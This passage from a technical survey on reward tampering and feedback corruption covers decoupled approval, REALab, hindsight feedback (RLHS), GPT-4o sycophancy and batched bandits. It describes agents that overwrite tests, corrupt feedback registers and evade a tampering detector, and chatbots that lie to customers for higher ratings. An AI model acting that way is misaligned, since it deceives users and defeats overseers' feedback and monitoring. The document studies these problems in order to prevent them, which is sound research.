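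$$c(s', k, \delta(s, k)) = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$$

The added amount $c_{s'}$ can depend on the situation the executed action led to, but not on the action the overseer is judging. The command that adds 10 to the next rating fits this description.

### The algorithm

A simpler scheme would have the agent describe each command to a person, wait for a rating, and only then run the command. The command couldn't affect its own rating, but somebody would have to be available at every step. Decoupled approval lets the overseer give ratings later. Its policy-gradient version works as follows:

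1. Start with a policy $\pi_\theta$.
2. Observe the current situation $s$.
3. Sample an action $a$ from the policy. Independently, sample a query $k$ from the same policy.
4. Execute $a$, which leads to $s'$, and read the rating $\tilde d$ for $k$, which $a$ may have corrupted.
5. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.
6. Continue from $s'$.

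The update in line 5 uses only the current rating, so the horizon is one step. It also uses $k$ rather than $a$, so it does not directly make the executed action more or less likely. Replacing line 3 with $k = a$ would turn the algorithm into ordinary myopic training on approval.

With additive corruption, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

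The last term splits into two averages because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, and the agent sampled $a$ and $k$ independently. The second average is zero for the same reason that a baseline cancels out in REINFORCE. The remaining update is the one the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval. If $k = a$, the term can't be split this way, because the corruption then varies with the query.

### Two actions

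Suppose the policy chooses between the honest command and the tampering command, and a single parameter sets the probability of tampering, currently $p = 0.1$. The gradient of the judged command's log-probability with respect to that parameter is $1 - p = 0.9$ if the judged command is the tampering one and $-p = -0.1$ if it is the honest one. Multiplying this gradient by the rating gives the push towards tampering.

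| Executed | Judged | Probability | Rating received | Push towards tampering | Probability × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 0.01 | 10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Tampering | Honest | 0.09 | 11 | −1.1 | −0.099 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Honest | 0.81 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.081 |

The last column adds up to −0.09, so tampering becomes less likely. The sum would be the same if nobody had touched the file. Without decoupling, only the first and last rows can occur, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The average push is then 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, so tampering becomes more likely.

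The corruption cancels only on average. In the first row, a single step can push the policy towards tampering by 9, a hundred times the size of the average push (0.09). The standard deviation of the pushes is about 0.96, so a batch needs about 110 steps to bring the typical error in its average down to 0.09. A larger corruption would require a larger batch.

Uesato and colleagues simulated the same two-action problem from 100 random starting policies. With decoupling, the policy favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs. No run did so without decoupling. The other five decoupled runs started with policies so likely to tamper that they hardly ever tried the honest action. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and four actions, and made the corruptions larger than the real rewards. The decoupled agent earned at least 80%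 of the approver's true return in all of them, compared with 35% for the agent without decoupling.

### When independent samples are still correlated

Sampling the two actions independently isn't enough to prevent tampering under every learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as it learns and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. When tampering has the higher estimate, the agent is likely to both tamper and ask about tampering, so ratings of tampering tend to include the 10-point bonus. When the honest action has the higher estimate, the agent mostly asks about that action and receives no bonus. The two samples are independent at any given moment but correlated over the whole of training, because both depend on the changing policy.

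In the two-action problem, this version settled on the honest action in only 15% of runs. Uesato and colleagues raised this to 98% by making updates larger for actions that the policy was less likely to select for judgment. The policy-gradient version doesn't need this correction because the gradient of the log-probability already divides by the action's probability.

### Apples and registers

The REALab platform simulates a 3D world in which an agent can physically tamper with its feedback. It stores each piece of feedback in a register, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks, and the training system reads whatever number results. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback.

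In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The approval came from an agent already trained on true rewards, which it received directly rather than through registers. It rated actions by their value for collecting apples, without accounting for tampering.

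| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewards read from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, rewards the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

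Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching from standard training to myopic approval. With policy gradients, that switch cut tampering by 60 percentage points, and decoupling cut it by another 12. With Q-learning, the figures were 52 and 14. The myopic agents collected apples as intended and didn't seek out chances to tamper, but when they came across a register, they threw it to get a high rating and then went back to collecting apples.

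The short horizon isn't the only cause of the larger reduction, though. The standard agent learned from rewards, whereas the myopic ones learned from ratings from an agent that already knew how to do the task. The policy-gradient agents also used a different base algorithm from the standard agent. Separating these effects would require another agent, for example one trained on the same ratings over a long horizon.

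The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because each decoupled agent differs from its counterpart only in which action the approver judges. If 6% is taken as the rate of accidental tampering, decoupling removed all of the remaining excess with policy gradients and 14 of the 20 excess percentage points with Q-learning. Each figure is an average of two training runs. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, except under standard training, where they differed by about 20. The effect of decoupling is much larger than 3 points, although two runs are a small sample. The policy-gradient agent's gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, could easily be due to chance.

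Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the approver had learned to avoid tampering. Standard training led to tampering in 68% of episodes, while every approval-based agent tampered in 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling is therefore most useful when the approver doesn't recognise tampering and the agent encounters a chance to tamper on its way to the goal.

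Penalising tampering directly worked much worse than decoupling. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the detector was more than 50% sure that the agent was tampering. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Decoupling doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so the agent gains no advantage by moving the blocks in an unfamiliar way.

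### Corruption that favours one action

The guarantee requires corruption to raise every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, a command could edit the ratings file so that it adds 10 only to the ratings of commands that edit the file.

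In the two-action example, the second row of the table would then show a rating of 1 instead of 11. The average push towards tampering becomes

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1)$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 0.1 and positive when it is above. A policy that tampers on 5% of steps would learn to stop, and one that tampers on 20% would learn to do it more. Without decoupling, the push is positive at any probability. Decoupling therefore still protects against this kind of tampering while it is rare, because the agent seldom executes and queries the same rare command in one step. The protection shrinks as the bonus grows. With a bonus of 1,000, the threshold is one step in a thousand. Uesato and colleagues suspected that some guarantee of this sort was possible but left the details to later work.

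Some actions corrupt their own rating even if they are never executed. Zhao and colleagues found that in the training run where a policy learned to write only empty openers, the judge marked about 90% of its answers as correct. Text like this misleads a judge when the judge reads it, so executing a different response does not prevent the tampering.

### Judging what never happened

Decoupled approval also assumes that the overseer's ratings are accurate. As in MONA, the overseer has to predict what a command would lead to, but here the agent usually executes a different command, so nobody sees whether the prediction was right. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by using a trained network as the approver. They acknowledge that decoupling may make it harder for people to give approval.

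Predictions like these are hard for language models as well. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a wrong action often passes every check of whether it is right. In its method, the agent predicts what an action will change, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests for these errors with commands that change nothing. The agent executes the action only if the tests rule out every one of these errors. On difficult tasks involving everyday apps, this raised the success rate by 15 to 25 percentage points over the best alternative. An overseer could probably use the same procedure to rate the coding agent's queries, but each rating would require extra commands.

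A designer who judges a different command from the one executed can't simply run the project's tests afterward to score it. The designer would have to run the unexecuted command in a separate copy of the project, and a command that overwrites the tests would still pass them.

Comparing actions without executing them is already practical in other settings. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one language model proposes several actions at each turn, another picks the best, and the agent executes only that one. Because the judgement determines which action the agent takes, this is closer to having a person rate each command before it runs than to decoupled approval. Waiting for the person's ratings made that scheme impractical, but a language model that answers in seconds would remove much of the wait. Designers willing to use such a model as the overseer may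 not need decoupling to stop a command from corrupting its own rating.

Developers can also prevent a model from altering its feedback. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a coding model write access to its own evaluator to study reward hacking, and notes that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than its own remedy. Decoupling is more useful where no permission setting would work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and could learn to change what satisfies the user.

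### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. Farquhar and colleagues say it is similar to MONA but relies on stronger assumptions. Their loan experiment with a frozen model used a related idea, but the overseer's rating still depended on the outcome of the action the agent took.

In the closest experiment, Africa and Ting trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded its answer, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

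When Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its own summaries were the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. With the external reward, quality reached about 0.20. The model still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when its grades were the reward, so more than half of the inflation was not caused by the reward. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right.

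This separates grades from reward altogether, which is possible only if the designer has another measure of quality that the model can't influence. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where the model could tamper with every available measure.

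## Is it safer to wait for the outcome before giving feedback?

Decoupled approval and MONA both require an overseer to rate an action before seeing its results. Waiting for the results doesn't always make the rating more informative.

### The same score, later

The clearest results on late feedback come from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few options and each choice earns a random reward. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not always choosing the option with the highest average.

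Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can increase regret. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. They showed how to adapt any learning method for such problems so that its expected regret after $n$ choices is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G^*_{i,n}]$$

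Here $\Delta_i$ is how much less option $i$ earns on average than the best option, and $G^*_{i,n}$ is the largest number of rewards for option $i$ outstanding at any one time. Delay adds the last term to the regret rather than multiplying the regret. If rewards arrive at most 200 choices late, no more than 200 can be outstanding, so that term stays limited however long learning continues.

The adapted method keeps a queue of late rewards for each option. When the original method picks an option, it gets the next reward in that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the adapted method keeps choosing that option until a reward arrives. The original method therefore learns from the same kind of rewards as it would without delay, and the only extra loss comes from the choices made while waiting.

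This regret is measured in proxy reward, so when a shortcut yields the most of it, a learner with low regret quickly adopts the shortcut.

Suppose the coding agent can either attempt an honest repair, which sometimes fails and earns 2.5 points on average, or overwrite the tests, which always earns 3.5. The agent alternates between them until it has the scores for its first 100 attempts, then sticks with whichever has the higher average. It settles on overwriting at attempt 101 if scores arrive without delay, and at attempt 301 if every score arrives 200 attempts late.

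| Attempts so far | Share that overwrite the tests, no delay | Share that overwrite the tests, delay of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 98.5% |

The delay leads to 100 extra honest attempts, each earning 1 point less than overwriting. That matches the last term of the formula, since at most 100 honest scores are outstanding at once. After attempt 301, the two agents behave identically.

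Delay might slow a language model down more than this, because a rare shortcut spreads gradually and each increase depends on rewards that arrive late. Suppose the shortcut's frequency rises at each training step by a tenth of what it was when the model wrote the responses now being scored. The frequency then doubles about every 7 steps without delay, and about every 12 with a delay of 10 steps. Even with the delay, the shortcut takes over if training continues.

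Delay can cost more in adversarial problems, where rewards may change arbitrarily from one choice to the next. A grader that designers keep revising might be somewhat like this. Joulani and colleagues' method for these problems runs several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own feedback. With a fixed delay of $d$ choices, it needs $d+1$ copies. If regret without delay grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the copies' combined regret grows like

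$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{n}{d+1}} = \sqrt{d+1}\,\sqrt{n}$$

so a delay of 99 choices multiplies the bound by 10. Joulani and colleagues had no proof that bandit learners must pay this much. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable regret as roughly $\sqrt{nK} + \sqrt{D}$, where $K$ is the number of options and $D$ is the sum of all the delays. Delay is a separate term here too, but with a fixed delay it keeps growing as the learner makes more choices. Even so, the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does about as well as the best single option.

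### Losing track of which action earned the reward

These methods require each late reward to be matched to the choice that earned it. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round. An online shop faces this problem when a customer buys something days after seeing several adverts.

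If the coding agent alternates between honest repairs and overwriting, and its scores arrive unlabelled after varying delays, the points from the two get mixed together. Both options then seem to earn about 3 points, so the agent can't tell which is better.

Pike-Burke and colleagues solve this by having the learner repeat one option many times in a row. If it overwrites the tests 1,000 times and the average delay is 20 attempts, only about 20 of the rewards arriving in that time come from earlier choices. The learner can then compare the averages and drop the worse option. With this method, delay again only adds to the regret, provided the learner knows the average delay and an upper limit on it.

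Ordinary training doesn't repeat one behaviour for long periods, so unlabelled feedback could prevent a model from learning a shortcut, but it would make honest repairs just as hard to learn. A training system can usually record which response each score belongs to. The problem is more likely when one signal covers many responses. If a user cancels a subscription after 200 conversations, for example, the developer may not know which of them led to the cancellation.

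### Feedback that knows more

A later signal can also contain new information. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training models to make predictions and rewarding them according to what happened. A language model that judges a prediction before the outcome is known has only the information that the predictor had, so it may make the same mistakes. The outcome can provide information that neither model had.

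The method uses events whose outcomes are already known, so the training run doesn't have to wait for them. It removes from the input anything that became available only after the prediction date.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, applied a similar idea to chatbots that give advice. When someone rates advice immediately, the rating depends partly on how they expect things to turn out. The chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, so training may reward it for doing so. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

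$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is how much the user can expect to benefit, given both. In an immediate rating, $s$ comes from the user's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot has influenced, while in a hindsight rating, $s$ comes from $P^W$, a world model that simulates outcomes without access to the conversation.

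A false claim about a television can still persuade the user to buy it, because the claim changes $z$. But the claim can't give the simulated television a feature it lacks, so the user discovers that the feature is missing before rating the chatbot. Simulation also spares real people the consequences of bad advice.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. That removes the chatbot's reason to mislead users about the outcome, but it could still gain reward from a consistent error. For example, if the world model always overrated one brand, training would reward the chatbot for recommending that brand.

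### Shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers trained small language models as advisers for an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course platform. Each customer chose one of three options, or none, based on a requirement such as 8K resolution. The model could see a table of features and prices, but the customer had to ask about the features.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, gave the feedback and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting, and in each comparison the model chose the better of two chatbots' services. It chose after the conversation in the immediate feedback setting, while in the partial hindsight setting it first learned about the outcome of the purchase.

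They measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

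| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, even though they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although its table didn't specify the resolution. With hindsight feedback, utility became positive. Satisfaction and utility also diverged under immediate feedback in the restaurant and course settings, where hindsight feedback again improved utility.

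When the chatbot's own, less capable model simulated the outcomes, the PPO utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Even a fairly crude simulation was therefore much better than immediate feedback.

Partial hindsight left another loophole. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which a $770 model and a $950 model both had. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so nothing in the outcome revealed the cheaper alternative. When the evaluator had full information about the options, satisfaction and utility matched more closely.

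Hindsight also misses anything that happens after the rating. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the measured difference in utility between two policies can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error could be as large as 6.3 after 10 steps but only 0.09 after 50. A chatbot whose bad advice causes trouble after two years would look good to an evaluator who waits two weeks.

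### What people thought afterwards

Most of the evidence for RLHS comes from simulated evaluators, but Liang and colleagues also tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

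| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings would therefore have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the more honest one. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten chatbot answers, and the participants weren't spending their own money. They also didn't provide any of the feedback used in training.

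To check the simulated feedback, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This result is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

Real users don't always discover that they have been misled. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with the chatbot Claude for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

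Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message they later regretted. But when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. The low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected, because expressions of regret helped to identify them. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Waiting doesn't make a rating more accurate if the user never notices the mistake.

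### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

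The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is less definite about the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case supports the argument against immediate feedback but doesn't show how much of the problem such feedback caused.

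Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of people, seemed to like the new version. The same kind of short-term approval that may have encouraged the flattery in training therefore also helped the update pass review.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that the company tracked whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they may not be a better guide to whether the advice helped, since a user may return because the advice worked or because the chatbot always agrees with them. According to a New York Times investigation described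 in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the flattering version had done well in A/B tests because users returned to it more often.

### When outcomes can mislead

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for a different reason. They regard RLHS as a proposed way to reduce sycophancy, a single-step hack, but argue that rating actions by their outcomes can reward multi-step hacks, as it did in their loan experiment with a frozen model. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they prefer to rate actions in advance and use other methods against single-step hacks.

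RLHS resembles that loan experiment in some ways. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated customer acts on it, and the result affects how training treats the advice. On Farquhar and colleagues' scale, one of the less safe ways to produce approval is for the overseer to finish the task in a simulator and use the resulting reward. An agent could then steer the overseer into completing a hack without realising it. Chatbots that give advice have many chances to do this because their purpose is to influence what people do next.

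The experiments probably came out differently because of how they measured success. Seeing an outcome can correct a mistaken prediction but not a flawed measure of success. In the shop, customers wanted a product that met their requirement, and the outcome showed whether they had got one. In the loan task, the final score itself rewarded the use of nationality.

RLHS also depends on simulating the outcome without giving the world model the conversation. This makes sense for a shop, where describing a television doesn't change it, but it doesn't work for an agent whose actions change the world directly. Simulating what happens to a software project requires the coding agent's commands, and those commands would include any tampering.

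| What the coding agent does | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reports that it has fixed the bug, and the user then runs the program | High, if the overseer believes the report | Low |
| Overwrites the tests, and the overseer then sees only that they pass | Low, if the overseer questions the change | High |
| Leaves a hidden fault that nobody runs into during the trial | High, if the overseer misses it | High |

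Waiting for the outcome is most useful for systems that mainly give advice, when users can soon see whether the advice was good and the system can't influence how they find out. When an agent can influence the evidence over many steps, it is safer to rate its actions before it takes them, provided the overseer understands them well enough to judge. Neither method helps with a fault that the overseer can't predict and nobody notices later.

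Simulated and real outcomes also carry different risks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a simulator has no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out. But the simulator also won't reveal harm that depends on those features. Real outcomes can reveal that harm, but only after it has happened, which is too late if the coding agent has deleted a customer's only copy of their data.

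## Does giving feedback in batches slow the discovery of loopholes?

A designer who waits for outcomes often collects many before updating the policy. Larger batches can slow the spread of a shortcut, but they don't stop the policy from finding it, because discovery depends on how many attempts the policy makes.

Suppose the coding agent at first overwrites the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and every update multiplies the odds of overwriting by 1.05. The odds are the probability that it overwrites the tests divided by the probability that it doesn't. One run has 200 updates with 256 attempts each, and another has 100 updates with 512 attempts each.

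| | 200 updates of 256 attempts | 100 updates of 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Expected overwrites if the policy never changed | 51 | 51 |
| Share of attempts that overwrite the tests at the end | 95% | 12% |

Both runs have the same number of chances to find the shortcut, but the run with larger batches has half as many updates to reinforce it. Another 100 updates would bring that run to 95% too. A rare legitimate skill would spread just as slowly, so the designer might compensate by making each update twice as large, which would also bring the run to 95%.

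A larger batch can even make the agent first encounter a loophole at an earlier update. If the agent overwrites the tests once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 256 has a 2.5% chance of containing an example, and a batch of 1,024 has an almost 10% chance.

Batching also doesn't change how precise each score is, though a designer can reduce that precision separately. If the grader rounds the fraction of tests passed to the nearest half, programs that pass 60% and 70% of the tests both score 0.5. The agent then gets no credit for improving from 60% to 70%, but it still scores 1 if it overwrites the tests.

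### Evidence from training runs

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that varies batch size or update frequency, keeps the number of attempts fixed, and measures reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues found that a shortcut spread after a few hundred rewarded responses. But they used 256 responses in every step, so their results can't be used to tell whether the number of responses or the number of updates matters more.

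Other experiments measure how batch size affects ordinary learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. When they raised the learning rate along with the batch size, batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts led to similar accuracy after the same number of responses. The model reached about 77% on a set of competition problems after 122,880 responses, whether these were split into 120 updates of 128 prompts or 15 updates of 1,024. The larger batches took 8.4 hours instead of 11.9, because the hardware was more efficient when generating many responses at once.

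Larger batches slowed learning when the researchers kept the learning rate the same. The model then needed 67% more responses with batches of 256 prompts than with batches of 128. With batches of 2,048 prompts or more, it needed 60% more responses even at a higher learning rate.

GRPO reinforces a shortcut that the grader accepts just as it reinforces a correct answer, so batch size probably affects both in similar ways. If a designer raises the learning rate so that the model still learns correct answers efficiently, larger batches will probably offer little protection against the shortcut. The shortcut might even become the model's main strategy after fewer hours of training.

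*AsyncWebRL* (2026) compared batches of 32 and 128 for agents that use websites, with the same learning rate. The agent improved faster at first with the smaller batches, but the two runs were about equal after ten hours. In both runs, the agent's outputs became less varied, and it took fewer steps and wrote more at each step. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on classic reinforcement learning tasks with groups of 8 to 128 episodes. Larger groups meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience, and groups of 8 generally did best.

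Sampling more responses to each prompt also changes the advantages in GRPO. If one response in a group of $G$ succeeds and the rest fail, its advantage is

$$\frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

which is 2.47 for a group of 8 and 7.88 for a group of 64. On a problem that the policy can't solve, training therefore reinforces a lone shortcut about three times as strongly in the larger group. Li and colleagues found that groups of 8 and 16 led to similar learning when the total number of responses was the same, but they favoured problems that the model solved about half the time. Lone successes would have been rare on those problems.

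Deng and colleagues found that cheating took over earlier when the policy gave more responses to each prompt. This is hard to interpret because they used 16 to 64 responses per prompt and measured onset in training steps. If each step covered the same number of prompts, going from 16 to 64 responses would quadruple the attempts per step. Cheating that took over at step 50 instead of step 100 would then have come after twice as many attempts.

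The order of the problems had a clearer effect. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, and cheating became dominant 97% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. Starting with easy problems led to earlier cheating than many other orderings did. They suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems to the end, where few correct answers compete with the shortcut.

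*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) varies group size and reports reward hacking, where the model gives short answers with little or no reasoning. However, it links the hacking to a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy, not to group size.

*Wrong the Same Way* suggests that even extremely large batches can't be relied on to prevent reward hacking. The paper trained a tiny network to multiply single digits and calculated most updates from the probabilities of all 100 possible answers to each problem, which removes sampling noise as an infinitely large batch would. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer to every problem, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points. With a learning rate a third as large, the average rise was only 3 points, which could have been chance. The size of each update can therefore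 make a big difference.

### How few batches a learner needs

Research on bandit problems also shows that a good learning method needs few rounds of feedback. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan for the next.

The method splits the first batch of patients equally between two treatments, then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, it gives that treatment to all later patients. Otherwise, it splits the next batch equally again. If the test is still inconclusive before the final batch, it gives everyone in that batch the treatment with the higher average result so far, because that batch's results will come too late to use.

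Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. Their learner tries all the remaining options equally often in each batch. It then drops any option whose average reward is below the best one's by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma \log(TK)}{\tau}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of choices, $K$ is the number of options, $\tau$ is how often the learner has tried each remaining option, and $\gamma$ is here a constant that sets how cautious it is. In the final batch, it chooses only the option with the highest average. With $M$ batches, the regret grows at most roughly like

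$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

A learner that gets feedback after every choice can achieve $\sqrt{KT}$. For a million choices, the table compares the part of each formula that depends on $T$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of batches | Power of $T$ | Value for a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
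| One for every choice | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Over a million choices, a learner that gets feedback in five batches does nearly as well as one that gets it after every choice, provided the batches are the right sizes. For three batches, the formula gives about 2,700 choices, then 136,000, then the remaining 861,000. Adjusting the sizes during learning brings little further benefit.

Suppose the coding agent uses this method to choose between honest repairs, which again earn 2.5 points on average, and overwriting the tests, which again earns 3.5. It tries each about 1,350 times in the first batch. The 1-point difference is then far too large to be chance, so the agent overwrites the tests in every later attempt. Honest repairs make up about 0.1% of the million attempts, even though the agent learned from its scores only twice.

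These bounds are for the hardest cases, where the options are difficult to tell apart. When the gap between options is fixed, the number of batches needed grows with the logarithm of the number of choices made. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that with that many batches, expected regret is at most a constant factor higher than with feedback after every choice.

A language model can't use this method directly, because it has far too many possible responses to try them all equally often. It also changes gradually, whereas a bandit learner can switch completely after one batch. Limiting the number of updates could therefore delay a shortcut longer in a language model than in a bandit learner, though it would probably harm useful skills as well.

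### Releasing less of the score

The strongest argument for coarse feedback comes from machine learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for a hidden set of answers, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. By submitting many times, they can use the scores to fit the hidden set's random peculiarities without getting better at the task.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with a simple attack. A participant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random submissions should produce a combined score of about 57%, although the participant knows nothing about the task and would score 50% on new questions.

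Their solution is an algorithm called the Ladder, which works as follows:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as 0.01.
2. Calculate the error rate of each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

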